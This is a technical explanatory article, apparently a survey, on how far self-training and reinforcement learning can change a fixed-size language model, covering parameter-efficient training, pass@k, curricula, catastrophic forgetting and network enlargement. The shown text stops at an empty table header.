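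Writing helps because a transformer can compute one gate of the circuit, write down the result and read it again when a later gate needs it. In the cups example, it writes the order of the cups after every instruction, so each step requires only the previous order and the next instruction. The number of layers still limits how much the transformer can compute between two written tokens, but it no longer limits the length of the whole calculation.

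Some of the limits depend on unproven assumptions. The cups problem is known to lie outside AC⁰. But if the precision of the numbers can grow with log n, transformers can solve problems in a larger class, TC⁰, whose circuits also have gates that take majority votes. Most experts believe that the cups problem lies outside TC⁰ too, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will find the right parameters, or at how many instructions a particular network will fail. To test the practical effect, Li and colleagues trained transformers on a version of the cup problem and two other tasks that seem to require many steps in a row. A few layers were enough when the networks wrote out their steps, but without written steps they needed many layers or failed altogether.

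### More steps with the same parameters

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, changed the number of steps without changing the number of parameters by sending each token through the same layers several times. In a test with invented biographies, networks with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they used their layers once or four times.

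The extra passes made a large difference to how well the networks did arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to work out nested arithmetic expressions without writing intermediate results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for expressions of three lengths.

| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, used once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
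| 3 layers, used four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 12 different layers, used once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The second and third networks do the same amount of computation per token, but the second has only a quarter as many layers to store. Reusing the same layers may make it easier to learn a procedure that applies the same rule repeatedly. The experiment separates storage from computation more directly than comparing small and large models could, because larger models usually have more of both.

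Developers have to build this kind of loop into a network before pretraining, or modify the network later. A model can reason in writing without such a change, and self-training can make it better at doing so. In STaR, GPT-J learned addition better from its own column-by-column working than from answers alone, with the same number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling on accuracy by allowing longer reasoning.

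Long reasoning helps only if each step is reliable. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, completes 100 steps without an error in 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 90%. Training on accepted attempts can make each step more reliable and teach the model to write down more steps. Every additional token uses compute, so the available compute replaces the number of layers as the practical limit on how long a model can reason.

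## How far can self-training change what a fixed-size model does?

It is tempting to conclude from the limits on storage that self-training can't change a model very much. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's parameters determine its behaviour.
2. A fixed number of parameters can store only a limited amount of information.
3. A large change in behaviour requires a large amount of new information.
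4. Self-training that aims for large changes will therefore soon reach the limit.

The first step is true for a given prompt and sampling method. Developers can also change a model's behaviour without training, for instance by putting documents in the prompt, but that doesn't affect what training can do. The second step agrees with the measurements, most of which lie between 1 and 4 bits per parameter. Pretraining may already have used much of this capacity, and then new information displaces old (see "What does a fixed-size model lose over repeated rounds, and can it be enlarged?").

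The third step is the weak one. The relevant measure is how much information it takes to specify the new behaviour, given what the model can already do, and this can be very little even if every answer changes. The instruction "Answer in French" has 16 characters, or 128 bits of plain text, yet a model that follows it changes nearly every word it writes. The personal details of a million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people come to 47.6 million bits, but storing them affects only the answers about those people.

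### How much storage reinforcement learning needs

LoRA lets developers choose how many parameters to train, so they can use it to test the third step. Fully training a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adjusts about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 1, LoRA instead adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to the matrix, so training adjusts only 8,192 parameters.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training such additions, at ranks from 1 to 512, with training all the parameters. In reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy at rank 1 as with full training, to within the random variation between runs. The company chose Llama because pretraining data had already made the Qwen models better at mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

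A second test used Qwen3-8B and a larger, harder set of problems. Progress was almost identical at every rank, including on unseen problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model learned to go back over its reasoning and check its work, whether it was trained with LoRA or with full training.

Supervised fine-tuning on two large collections of example answers, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, gave a different result. High-rank additions learned about as well as the full network. Low-rank additions kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. They kept learning, but each further step brought less improvement.

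A simple calculation explains the difference. One of the reinforcement learning runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of 320,000 rewards. Each reward carries at most one bit, so the model had at most 320,000 bits to absorb. A rank-1 addition to Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. If each parameter can store 2 bits, as the measurements on LoRA suggest, the addition can hold 6 million bits, almost 19 times that maximum.

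Example answers fill this space much faster than rewards do. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text contains around 1 bit of information per token, so 1,000 worked solutions of 6,000 tokens each could fill the rank-1 addition. This overstates the capacity needed, because a model can learn from a solution without memorising it word for word. But it shows why an addition with ample capacity for learning from rewards can be too small for a large set of texts.

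Longer training runs need more trainable parameters, though still a small number compared with the whole network. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million rollouts, which provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, or one per rollout. Thinking Machines predicts that training a low-rank addition to the model would be enough to reproduce the results, but did not test this.

The count applies only to the common kind of reinforcement learning in which a single score at the end drives the update, and other methods could extract more from each rollout. It also doesn't measure whether training is stable. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that raising the rank beyond a threshold can cause sudden and irreversible failure in reinforcement learning at moderate batch sizes. In such a case, adding trainable parameters to raise the ceiling makes the result worse.

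### Training 13 parameters

Even at rank 1, LoRA needs one number for every row and column of a matrix. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below this with a method they call TinyLoRA. It changes each matrix W to

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the few directions in which W acts most strongly. The matrices P contain fixed random numbers, and training changes only the weights v. Several matrices can share the same weights, so the whole network can have as few as one trained parameter.

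On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, training just 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits. The run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, so the rewards could have contained up to 90,000 bits. The 15-point improvement therefore required storing only a tiny part of that information.

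Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a written solution does not show which of its features matter, so the model has to treat the method, the phrasing and the punctuation as equally worth learning. Reinforcement learning consistently reinforces only the features that correlate with success, and the effects of the others tend to cancel out over many fresh attempts.

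This comparison doesn't show how much storage STaR and similar methods need, because the solutions in the supervised runs did not come from the model being trained. Morris and colleagues note that training a model on its own output might behave differently. A model's own accepted solutions contain less that is new to it, so learning them may require a smaller addition to the model.

A second set of experiments used harder training problems. The table shows average scores over six mathematics tests, in percent, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

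| Model | Untrained | Fewest parameters | A few hundred | About 100,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 46.9 (129,024) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 54.6 (100,352) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 55.0 (100,352) | 59.5 |

With 13 added parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training, and with 196 it achieved 87%. The mathematics model needed more parameters. It achieved only 29% of the possible gain with 196 and was still 4.5 points short with 100,352. Small additions can therefore achieve most of the improvement in some models, but they don't fully replace larger additions.

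The exact shares are uncertain because the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier publication, and one of the six tests has only 30 problems. The untrained score also varies between experiments, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starting at 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment but 88.2% in the second set. In the second set, training 13 parameters raised the score to only 91.8%. If the prompt or answer format caused the difference in starting scores, it may also have caused much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment.

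The base model matters a lot. Llama models hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. Morris and colleagues think the network may already contain the knowledge needed for these problems, so training only has to change the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. They also mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

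The 13 parameters only adjust how the model uses its billions of frozen parameters, which contain the method for solving word problems. These experiments show that a large improvement does not always require a lot of storage. But they cover only mathematics and leave open whether training can also produce abilities that the base model lacks.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers usually approach this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

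1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%, because the base model nearly always solved both problems at least once in 256 attempts at each.

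Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families, training algorithms, and mathematics and programming tasks. Models trained with RLVR did better when allowed few attempts at a problem, but their base models caught up with or overtook them when both were allowed many. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Their paper was runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and much of the later work responds to it.

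Its conclusion is consistent with the very small additions, since making a model more likely to produce solutions it can already reach should take less information than teaching it new ones. It is also consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that pass@k for large k fell over repeated rounds of self-training.

However, pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, partly because some successes are guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts. Finding the answer once in 256 attempts is also of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

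More fundamentally, the result depends on how many attempts the researchers allow. If the sampling method never rules out a token entirely, any model, even one with random parameters, will eventually write any solution. By that standard, the base model could already do every task. To call an ability new, researchers have to choose a minimum success rate that counts as having it, and much of the disagreement comes from this choice.

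### Training on single steps

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) count a model as unable to solve a problem if it fails 128 times in a row. They argue that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities, by this standard, just by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. For example, a model that gets each step of a five-step task right 30% of the time completes the task in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 70%, it completes the task in 0.7⁵, or 17%, of attempts.

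To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four symbolic systems that the models were unlikely to know from pretraining. One uses coded movements along a line, another uses the positions of three letter wheels, and the other two are based on knitting instructions and a Rubik's Cube. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families trained on 12,800 exercises, each with a single operation. They were then tested on 800 exercises that combined two to five operations.

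After training, the model could solve 22.6% of the combined exercises that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, where solving an exercise meant succeeding in at least one attempt in eight. It succeeded on these newly solvable exercises about 60% of the time on average. The product of the success rates for the single steps predicted success on the whole exercise well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

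The result is compatible with that of Yue and colleagues. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has about a three-in-four chance of failing 128 times in a row, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000 attempts. The same improvement therefore looks like a new ability if the limit is 128 attempts, but not if it is 2,000. Either way, going from one success in 400 attempts to one in six is a real gain for most practical purposes.

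Some of the exercises that base models seemed unable to do may have become solvable merely because the models learned the answer format or notation. Average rewards started near zero in all three families, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly and appeared in the required place.

Training on single steps also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations that they had done well before, while Qwen models mostly kept their earlier skills. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it can make a model worse at a few exercises if the gains on others are larger.

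### A few decisive tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined the generated text to find where the improvement came from. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then used the base and trained models together to generate answers. At every position, they computed each model's most likely next token. If the two tokens matched, the program sampled from the base model. If they differed, it used the trained model's token.

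This hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, yet it solved 18.4% of the problems on the first attempt, which amounts to about 90% of the full gain from training. Those few tokens had a large effect because the base model continued from each of them. The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost as long as the trained model's.

Some of the gain came from the first word of the answer. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and when Zhang and colleagues made the base model do the same, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, an increase of about a third of the full gain. The effect is fragile, since starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. Still, it is an extreme example of a change that takes almost no storage, because developers could make it by adding one word to the start of the answer.

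The rest was harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's text at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.5%. After the same opening, using the base model's most likely token wherever the two versions disagreed gave 14.7%. The trained model had apparently learned which choice to make at a particular point in a particular solution. That knowledge is in its parameters, so a small share of changed tokens doesn't prove that little information changed.

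The hybrid also helps explain pass@k. The table gives the percentage of the 120 problems solved within k attempts, from a separate run with more samples.

| Version | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
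| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

As in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base models caught up with the trained ones at 256 attempts, but the hybrids solved more problems than either. The trained models' choices are therefore useful on hard problems too. This doesn't show when a trained model writes the whole answer, possibly because its answers vary less. In 16 answers to the same problem, the trained 4B model produced 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the hybrid.

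The hybrid's lead over the trained 4B model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues did not establish that the loss of variety causes the trained model's weakness at large k, or that the hybrid uses solutions the base model could never have written. The hybrid also runs two models for every token, so it is a tool for analysis, not an efficient way to get better answers.

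### The exploration barrier

All these gains depend on the model succeeding at least occasionally during training. Suppose it solves a problem once in a million attempts. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁶⁴, or about 0.006%. On average, the model would need a million attempts to produce one correct solution. At 10,000 tokens each, those attempts would take an 8-billion-parameter model roughly 1,000 to 1,400 hours to generate on an H100.

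If all the attempts fail, none is better than the average, and there is nothing to learn from. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) names this as a fundamental limitation of RLVR. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the probability that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure as

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ.

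With 64 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 100% if the success rate per attempt is 10%, 47% if it is 1%, and 6% if it is 0.1%. When the success rate p is very small, this chance is about G · p, where G is the number of attempts, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance but still leaves it small.

This formula does not include the number of parameters. A network with plenty of spare capacity still learns nothing from a problem it never solves. The same is true of fine-tuning on accepted answers, because no answer passes the filter. This barrier can look like a capacity limit because accuracy stops rising in both cases.

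### Stepping stones

Developers can often overcome the barrier by training on easier tasks first. Suppose the one-in-a-million problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right 25% of the time. The chance of completing all ten is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. But on single-step exercises, nearly every group of 64 attempts contains both successes and failures, so the model can learn.

If this training raises the success rate per step to 50%, the model solves the full problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and 6% of groups contain a success. At 80% per step, it solves the full problem in 11% of attempts, which is often enough to use reinforcement learning on the full problem directly. The calculation assumes that errors in different steps are independent and that the developers can check the steps separately. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that the first stage of this plan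 can work, because their models never trained on combined exercises.

GPT-J similarly progressed from easier to harder problems when it learned addition in the STaR experiments. Training on short sums prepared the model for long ones, so no one had to divide the sums into steps.

Another method, which Cai and colleagues list among earlier approaches as reverse curriculum learning, works backwards from a known solution. If the solution has ten steps, the developers give the model the first nine and ask only for the last. When it does this reliably, they give it eight, and so on until it solves the whole problem. The model never has to get ten uncertain steps right at once, but someone has to supply a worked solution for each training problem.

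Hints like those in STaR require only the correct answer, not a worked solution. However, the model may invent a poor justification for an answer that is already in its prompt, and checking the final answer can't detect this.

Practicing on easier tasks doesn't help a model with tasks that have no easier parts. A model that has to guess a random six-digit code succeeds about once in a million attempts. Practicing on other codes or shorter ones won't improve its chances, because each code is unrelated to the rest. Obscure facts are similarly unrelated, so the model can only get them from an outside source.

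### Help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues combined easier problems with a little outside help. They had each of five models attempt every training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model rarely or never solved. The model trained on these solutions, then by reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty, including enough that it could solve. They ran the procedure three times.

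The evaluation used AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Summed across the five models, the base versions failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts. After the training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before, which left 350 unsolved.

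This is the most direct evidence that training can extend the set of problems a model solves within a large number of attempts. But it is not pure self-training, because the teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation. The published comparison does not separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of choosing suitable problems.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. But it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, while the curriculum raised it to 88.0%. Whether reinforcement learning narrows or widens the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend on the model and the training method.

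The size of the improvement is also uncertain because some of the reported figures are inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported 86 unsolved problems conflict with its pass@256 scores, which imply about 53. Cai and colleagues give Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH500 before training as 20.3%, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the pretrained version of the same model. A limit on answer length or a strict answer format may have lowered the 20.3% score. If so, part of the gain would come from learning to finish answers within the limit or format them correctly.

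### Which limit a run meets first

The argument about fixed size is right for some runs and wrong for others, depending on what the model is supposed to learn.

| Purpose of the run | First limit it is likely to meet |
|---|---|
| Adding many unrelated facts | Storage, and how often training presents each fact |
| Training a small LoRA addition on a large set of texts | Storage in the addition |
| Improving at problems the model sometimes solves | The number of rewards and how accurate they are |
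| Learning problems the model almost never solves | The lack of successful attempts |
| Solving problems that require very long reasoning | The reliability of each step, and compute |

When accuracy stops rising, developers can test for a storage limit by repeating the run with more trainable parameters, as Thinking Machines did by comparing ranks. If the run with more parameters levels off at the same accuracy, as it did in Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments, storage is not the cause. Developers can then check the share of problems on which every attempt fails. If that share is high, the run needs easier problems or hints. If it is low, the rewards may be wrong, or the remaining problems may be too easy to teach the model much.

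The number of parameters still matters, but mostly because larger models start with more knowledge and skill. They solve more problems before reinforcement learning begins, so they receive useful rewards on more of them. In a rough comparison using Zhang and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning made up for having half the parameters when the model had one attempt at each problem, but not when it had 256. Training raised the 4B model's accuracy on the first attempt to 19.8%, the same as the untrained 8B model's. With 256 attempts, the untrained 8B model solved 68.3% of the problems and the trained 4B model solved 61.4%.

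## What does a fixed-size model lose over repeated rounds, and can it be enlarged?

Each round of self-training changes parameters that the model's older abilities also depend on, so the model can become much worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network with no spare capacity has to overwrite something to learn more, but forgetting can also happen in a network with plenty of free capacity.

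### How an update damages an old ability

A training step on new data changes the parameters by −η · g_new, where η is the learning rate and g_new is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the new data rises fastest. For a small step, the loss on the old data changes by about

−η · (g_old · g_new),

where g_old is the gradient of the old loss. If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, the product is negative and the old loss rises. Training on new data alone can't correct this, because it never computes g_old.

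Even a model with two parameters can partly lose an old task when it is trained on a new one. Suppose the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and the new task is to output 0 for the input (1, 1). The parameters (1, −1) solve both. Training on the old task from (0, 0) leads to (1, 0), which outputs 1 on the new task. Training on the new task then lowers both parameters equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (0.5, −0.5). The new output is right, but the old one has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Alternating between the tasks would have led to (1, −1). Adding a thousand parameters would not help if their inputs were zero in both tasks.

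Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, produced the same effect in a small image network with about 536,000 parameters. They trained it to sort 500 pictures of handwritten digits into even and odd, and to recognise the clothing in 500 other pictures. When they continued training on digits only, the network got worse at recognising clothing. The labels of all 1,000 pictures contain at most 3,300 bits, less than 1% of what the network could store at one bit per parameter.

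*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that mixes an old and a new behaviour and can represent both exactly. If the training data contain only the new behaviour, the best fit gives the old one zero weight, so even perfect training erases it. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new data. In this model, if 5% of the data show the old behaviour, the best fit gives it a weight of 5%.

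### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested repeated updates directly in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In their method, SEAL, a language model reads a passage and lists its implications. They then train a LoRA adapter on this list, which they call a self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The model also learns to write better self-edits. Qwen2.5-7B wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and Zweiger and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each one. For each passage, they kept the self-edit whose copy answered the most questions correctly. They then trained the model to write self-edits more like those 50, and repeated the procedure once with new passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about other passages, after training on one passage at a time or on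 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL's self-edits were at least as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI. Part of the gain may come from length, since asking for longer self-edits in the prompt also improved results. But reinforcement learning added a similar margin on top of these prompts.

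Zweiger and colleagues also had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct choose data transformations and training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it learned to choose. The test used only eight puzzles, all selected because they were solvable with suitable settings.

Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in sequence and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. The reward had not penalised such losses. Although the model writes the self-edits it trains on, they add facts that are new to its parameters, because it has the passage in its prompt when writing but not when training.

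Each evaluation of a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it involves training and testing a copy of the model. With three repeats per self-edit, one round of 50 passages required 750 evaluations and took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. At that rate, a million passages would take 240,000 GPU-hours. A developer needs these evaluations only while the model is learning to write self-edits, but must have questions with known answers for every passage.

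### Why training on a model's own samples forgets less

*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on solutions from an outside source. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, with many settings. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks while scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised training reached similar performance on the new tasks only with large losses on the old ones.

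They measured the model's drift as the average, over prompts x from the new task, of

Σ p₀(y | x) · log [p₀(y | x) / p(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, p₀ is the model before training and p the model afterwards. This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if training has not changed the probabilities. In the small image network, a curve based on drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%. Measures of how far the parameters had moved did much worse in the image network.

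Training a model on its own samples keeps the drift small. Suppose, for example, that a model gives correct solution A 30% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Keeping only its correct samples produces a mixture of 75% A and 25% B, whereas an outside source might supply only B. The distance from the original model, Σ q · log(q/p₀), where q is the new distribution and p₀ the original, is 0.92 for the mixture and 2.30 for B alone. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own samples gives the smallest such distance of any distribution that is always correct. Their proof uses the KL divergence with the two models swapped relative to their own measure, so it doesn't fully explain why that measure predicts forgetting so well.

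This advantage doesn't depend on learning from failed attempts. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as ordinary reinforcement learning. Supervised training on another model's correct and incorrect answers caused about as much forgetting as training on that model's correct answers alone. Fine-tuning on accepted answers should therefore cause less forgetting too, provided the answers come from the current model.

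*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to tokens that the model gives a low probability because it is confident of a different one. Such tokens are common in outside text but rare in the model's own samples. Leaving them out of supervised training almost eliminated forgetting on the tested benchmarks. The source of the text matters for the same reason. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model.

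### Challenges from 2026

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from the choice of training settings. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on older tasks. In another test, with Llama-3.1-8B, well-tuned supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

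Joshi and colleagues mainly compare against self-distillation fine-tuning, from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the model with an example solution in its prompt. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points, when they chose the settings for the new and old tasks together.

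| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on old tasks | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar examination | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation was clearly better than supervised training only on the bar examination, but the model forgot little over a wider range of learning rates. On chemistry, choosing the settings for supervised training by the new task alone gained another 2.2 points on that task and lost another 7.1 on the old ones. Developers therefore have to test old abilities whichever method they use.

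Most of the losses occurred in tests where the model had to write code, solutions or other free text, while multiple-choice scores changed much less. Some of the knowledge may therefore remain in the parameters even though the model no longer uses it properly in its answers. The 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, so a lack of capacity alone doesn't explain the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues had found similar trade-offs for supervised training at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

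Reinforcement learning can also cause severe forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that process both images and text on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation and financial charts, and the models lost earlier skills. They argue that drift on the new task predicts forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar. Their theory instead limits the loss on an old task to

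B · √(H · D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. This limit is too loose to guarantee much. With answers of 1,000 tokens and a D of only 0.001, it still allows a loss of 71% of the reward range.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the parts that combine information from different tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model still used about 68% of the heads that the original had used for chemistry questions, compared with 52% after supervised training. The reinforcement learning model also kept more of its older skills, despite a larger KL divergence from the original model. This is weak evidence against *RL's Razor*, because it comes from one model and measures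 the divergence on old tasks. The reinforcement learning run also started from the supervised model, so the two methods had different starting points.

Training on samples from the current model does not guarantee a small drift either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows mathematically that self-distillation can move the model further than the minimum needed for a given success rate, because the copy with the solution in its prompt may assign higher probability to different answers than the original model does. Practising old tasks is a more direct safeguard. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the latest model answer a small number of old prompts, keeps the answers that earn a good reward and mixes them into the next round. Low-scoring answers worked worse than the original examples, so this kind of replay still needs a reliable filter.

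### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network harder to improve. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion.

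To find the cause, they trained networks of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage after longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. At first, the improvement in the base model outweighs this added sensitivity, but beyond some point it no longer does. Smaller updates delay that point but can limit what the model learns.

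The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did not show this decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, a ratio the larger model would reach only at 17.5 trillion tokens. Whether this ratio sets the limit is unknown. Springer and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning, so their result is a reason for caution about long self-training runs but cannot be used to predict when they will fail.

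Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new material, whether or not it remembers the old. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained small language models, with 5 to 314 million parameters outside the embedding table, on a series of languages and measured how well they could still learn Vietnamese, which was held out. Models of every size eventually got worse at this. Larger models lasted longer, but doubling the size less than doubled the time before the decline. The decline also appeared when the mixture of languages stayed the same, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause. No comparable measurement establishes when a model with billions of parameters would begin to decline.

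### Adding parameters to a trained network

Developers can enlarge a network partway through training and continue from there. They have three main ways to do this.

**Copying neurons** makes the layers wider. A neuron with the value 3 and an output weight of 4 contributes 3 × 4 = 12 to the next layer. Developers can replace it with two copies, each with an output weight of 2, which together still contribute 6 + 6 = 12. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) describes this rule for whole layers. The enlarged network initially behaves exactly like the old one. But identical copies with equal output weights receive identical updates, so developers have to add a little noise or divide the weights unequally before the copies can learn different things.

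**Stacking layers** makes the network deeper. The simplest version copies the whole stack and runs the copy after the original, with its own parameters. This changes the output, because the copy receives input unlike what it was trained on, and the network needs further training to recover. *UpLoop* (2026) grows a network in two steps. To reach 32 layers, it starts with 8 and stacks them to make 16. It then keeps the first four and last four layers and uses three copies of the middle eight (4 + 24 + 4 = 32).

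**Turning dense layers into experts** produces a mixture-of-experts network. Developers copy each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes every token separately, and add a small router that selects which copies handle each token. If the copies are identical and the router's weights add up to 1, the output doesn't change at first. The copies then gradually specialise as they receive different tokens.

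The table applies each method to Llama 3.1 8B. The first method widens only the feed-forward blocks, which contain about 5.6 of the 8 billion parameters. Training memory is calculated at 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure for 16-bit training with the Adam optimiser.

| Network | Parameters | Memory for parameters | Training memory | Compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
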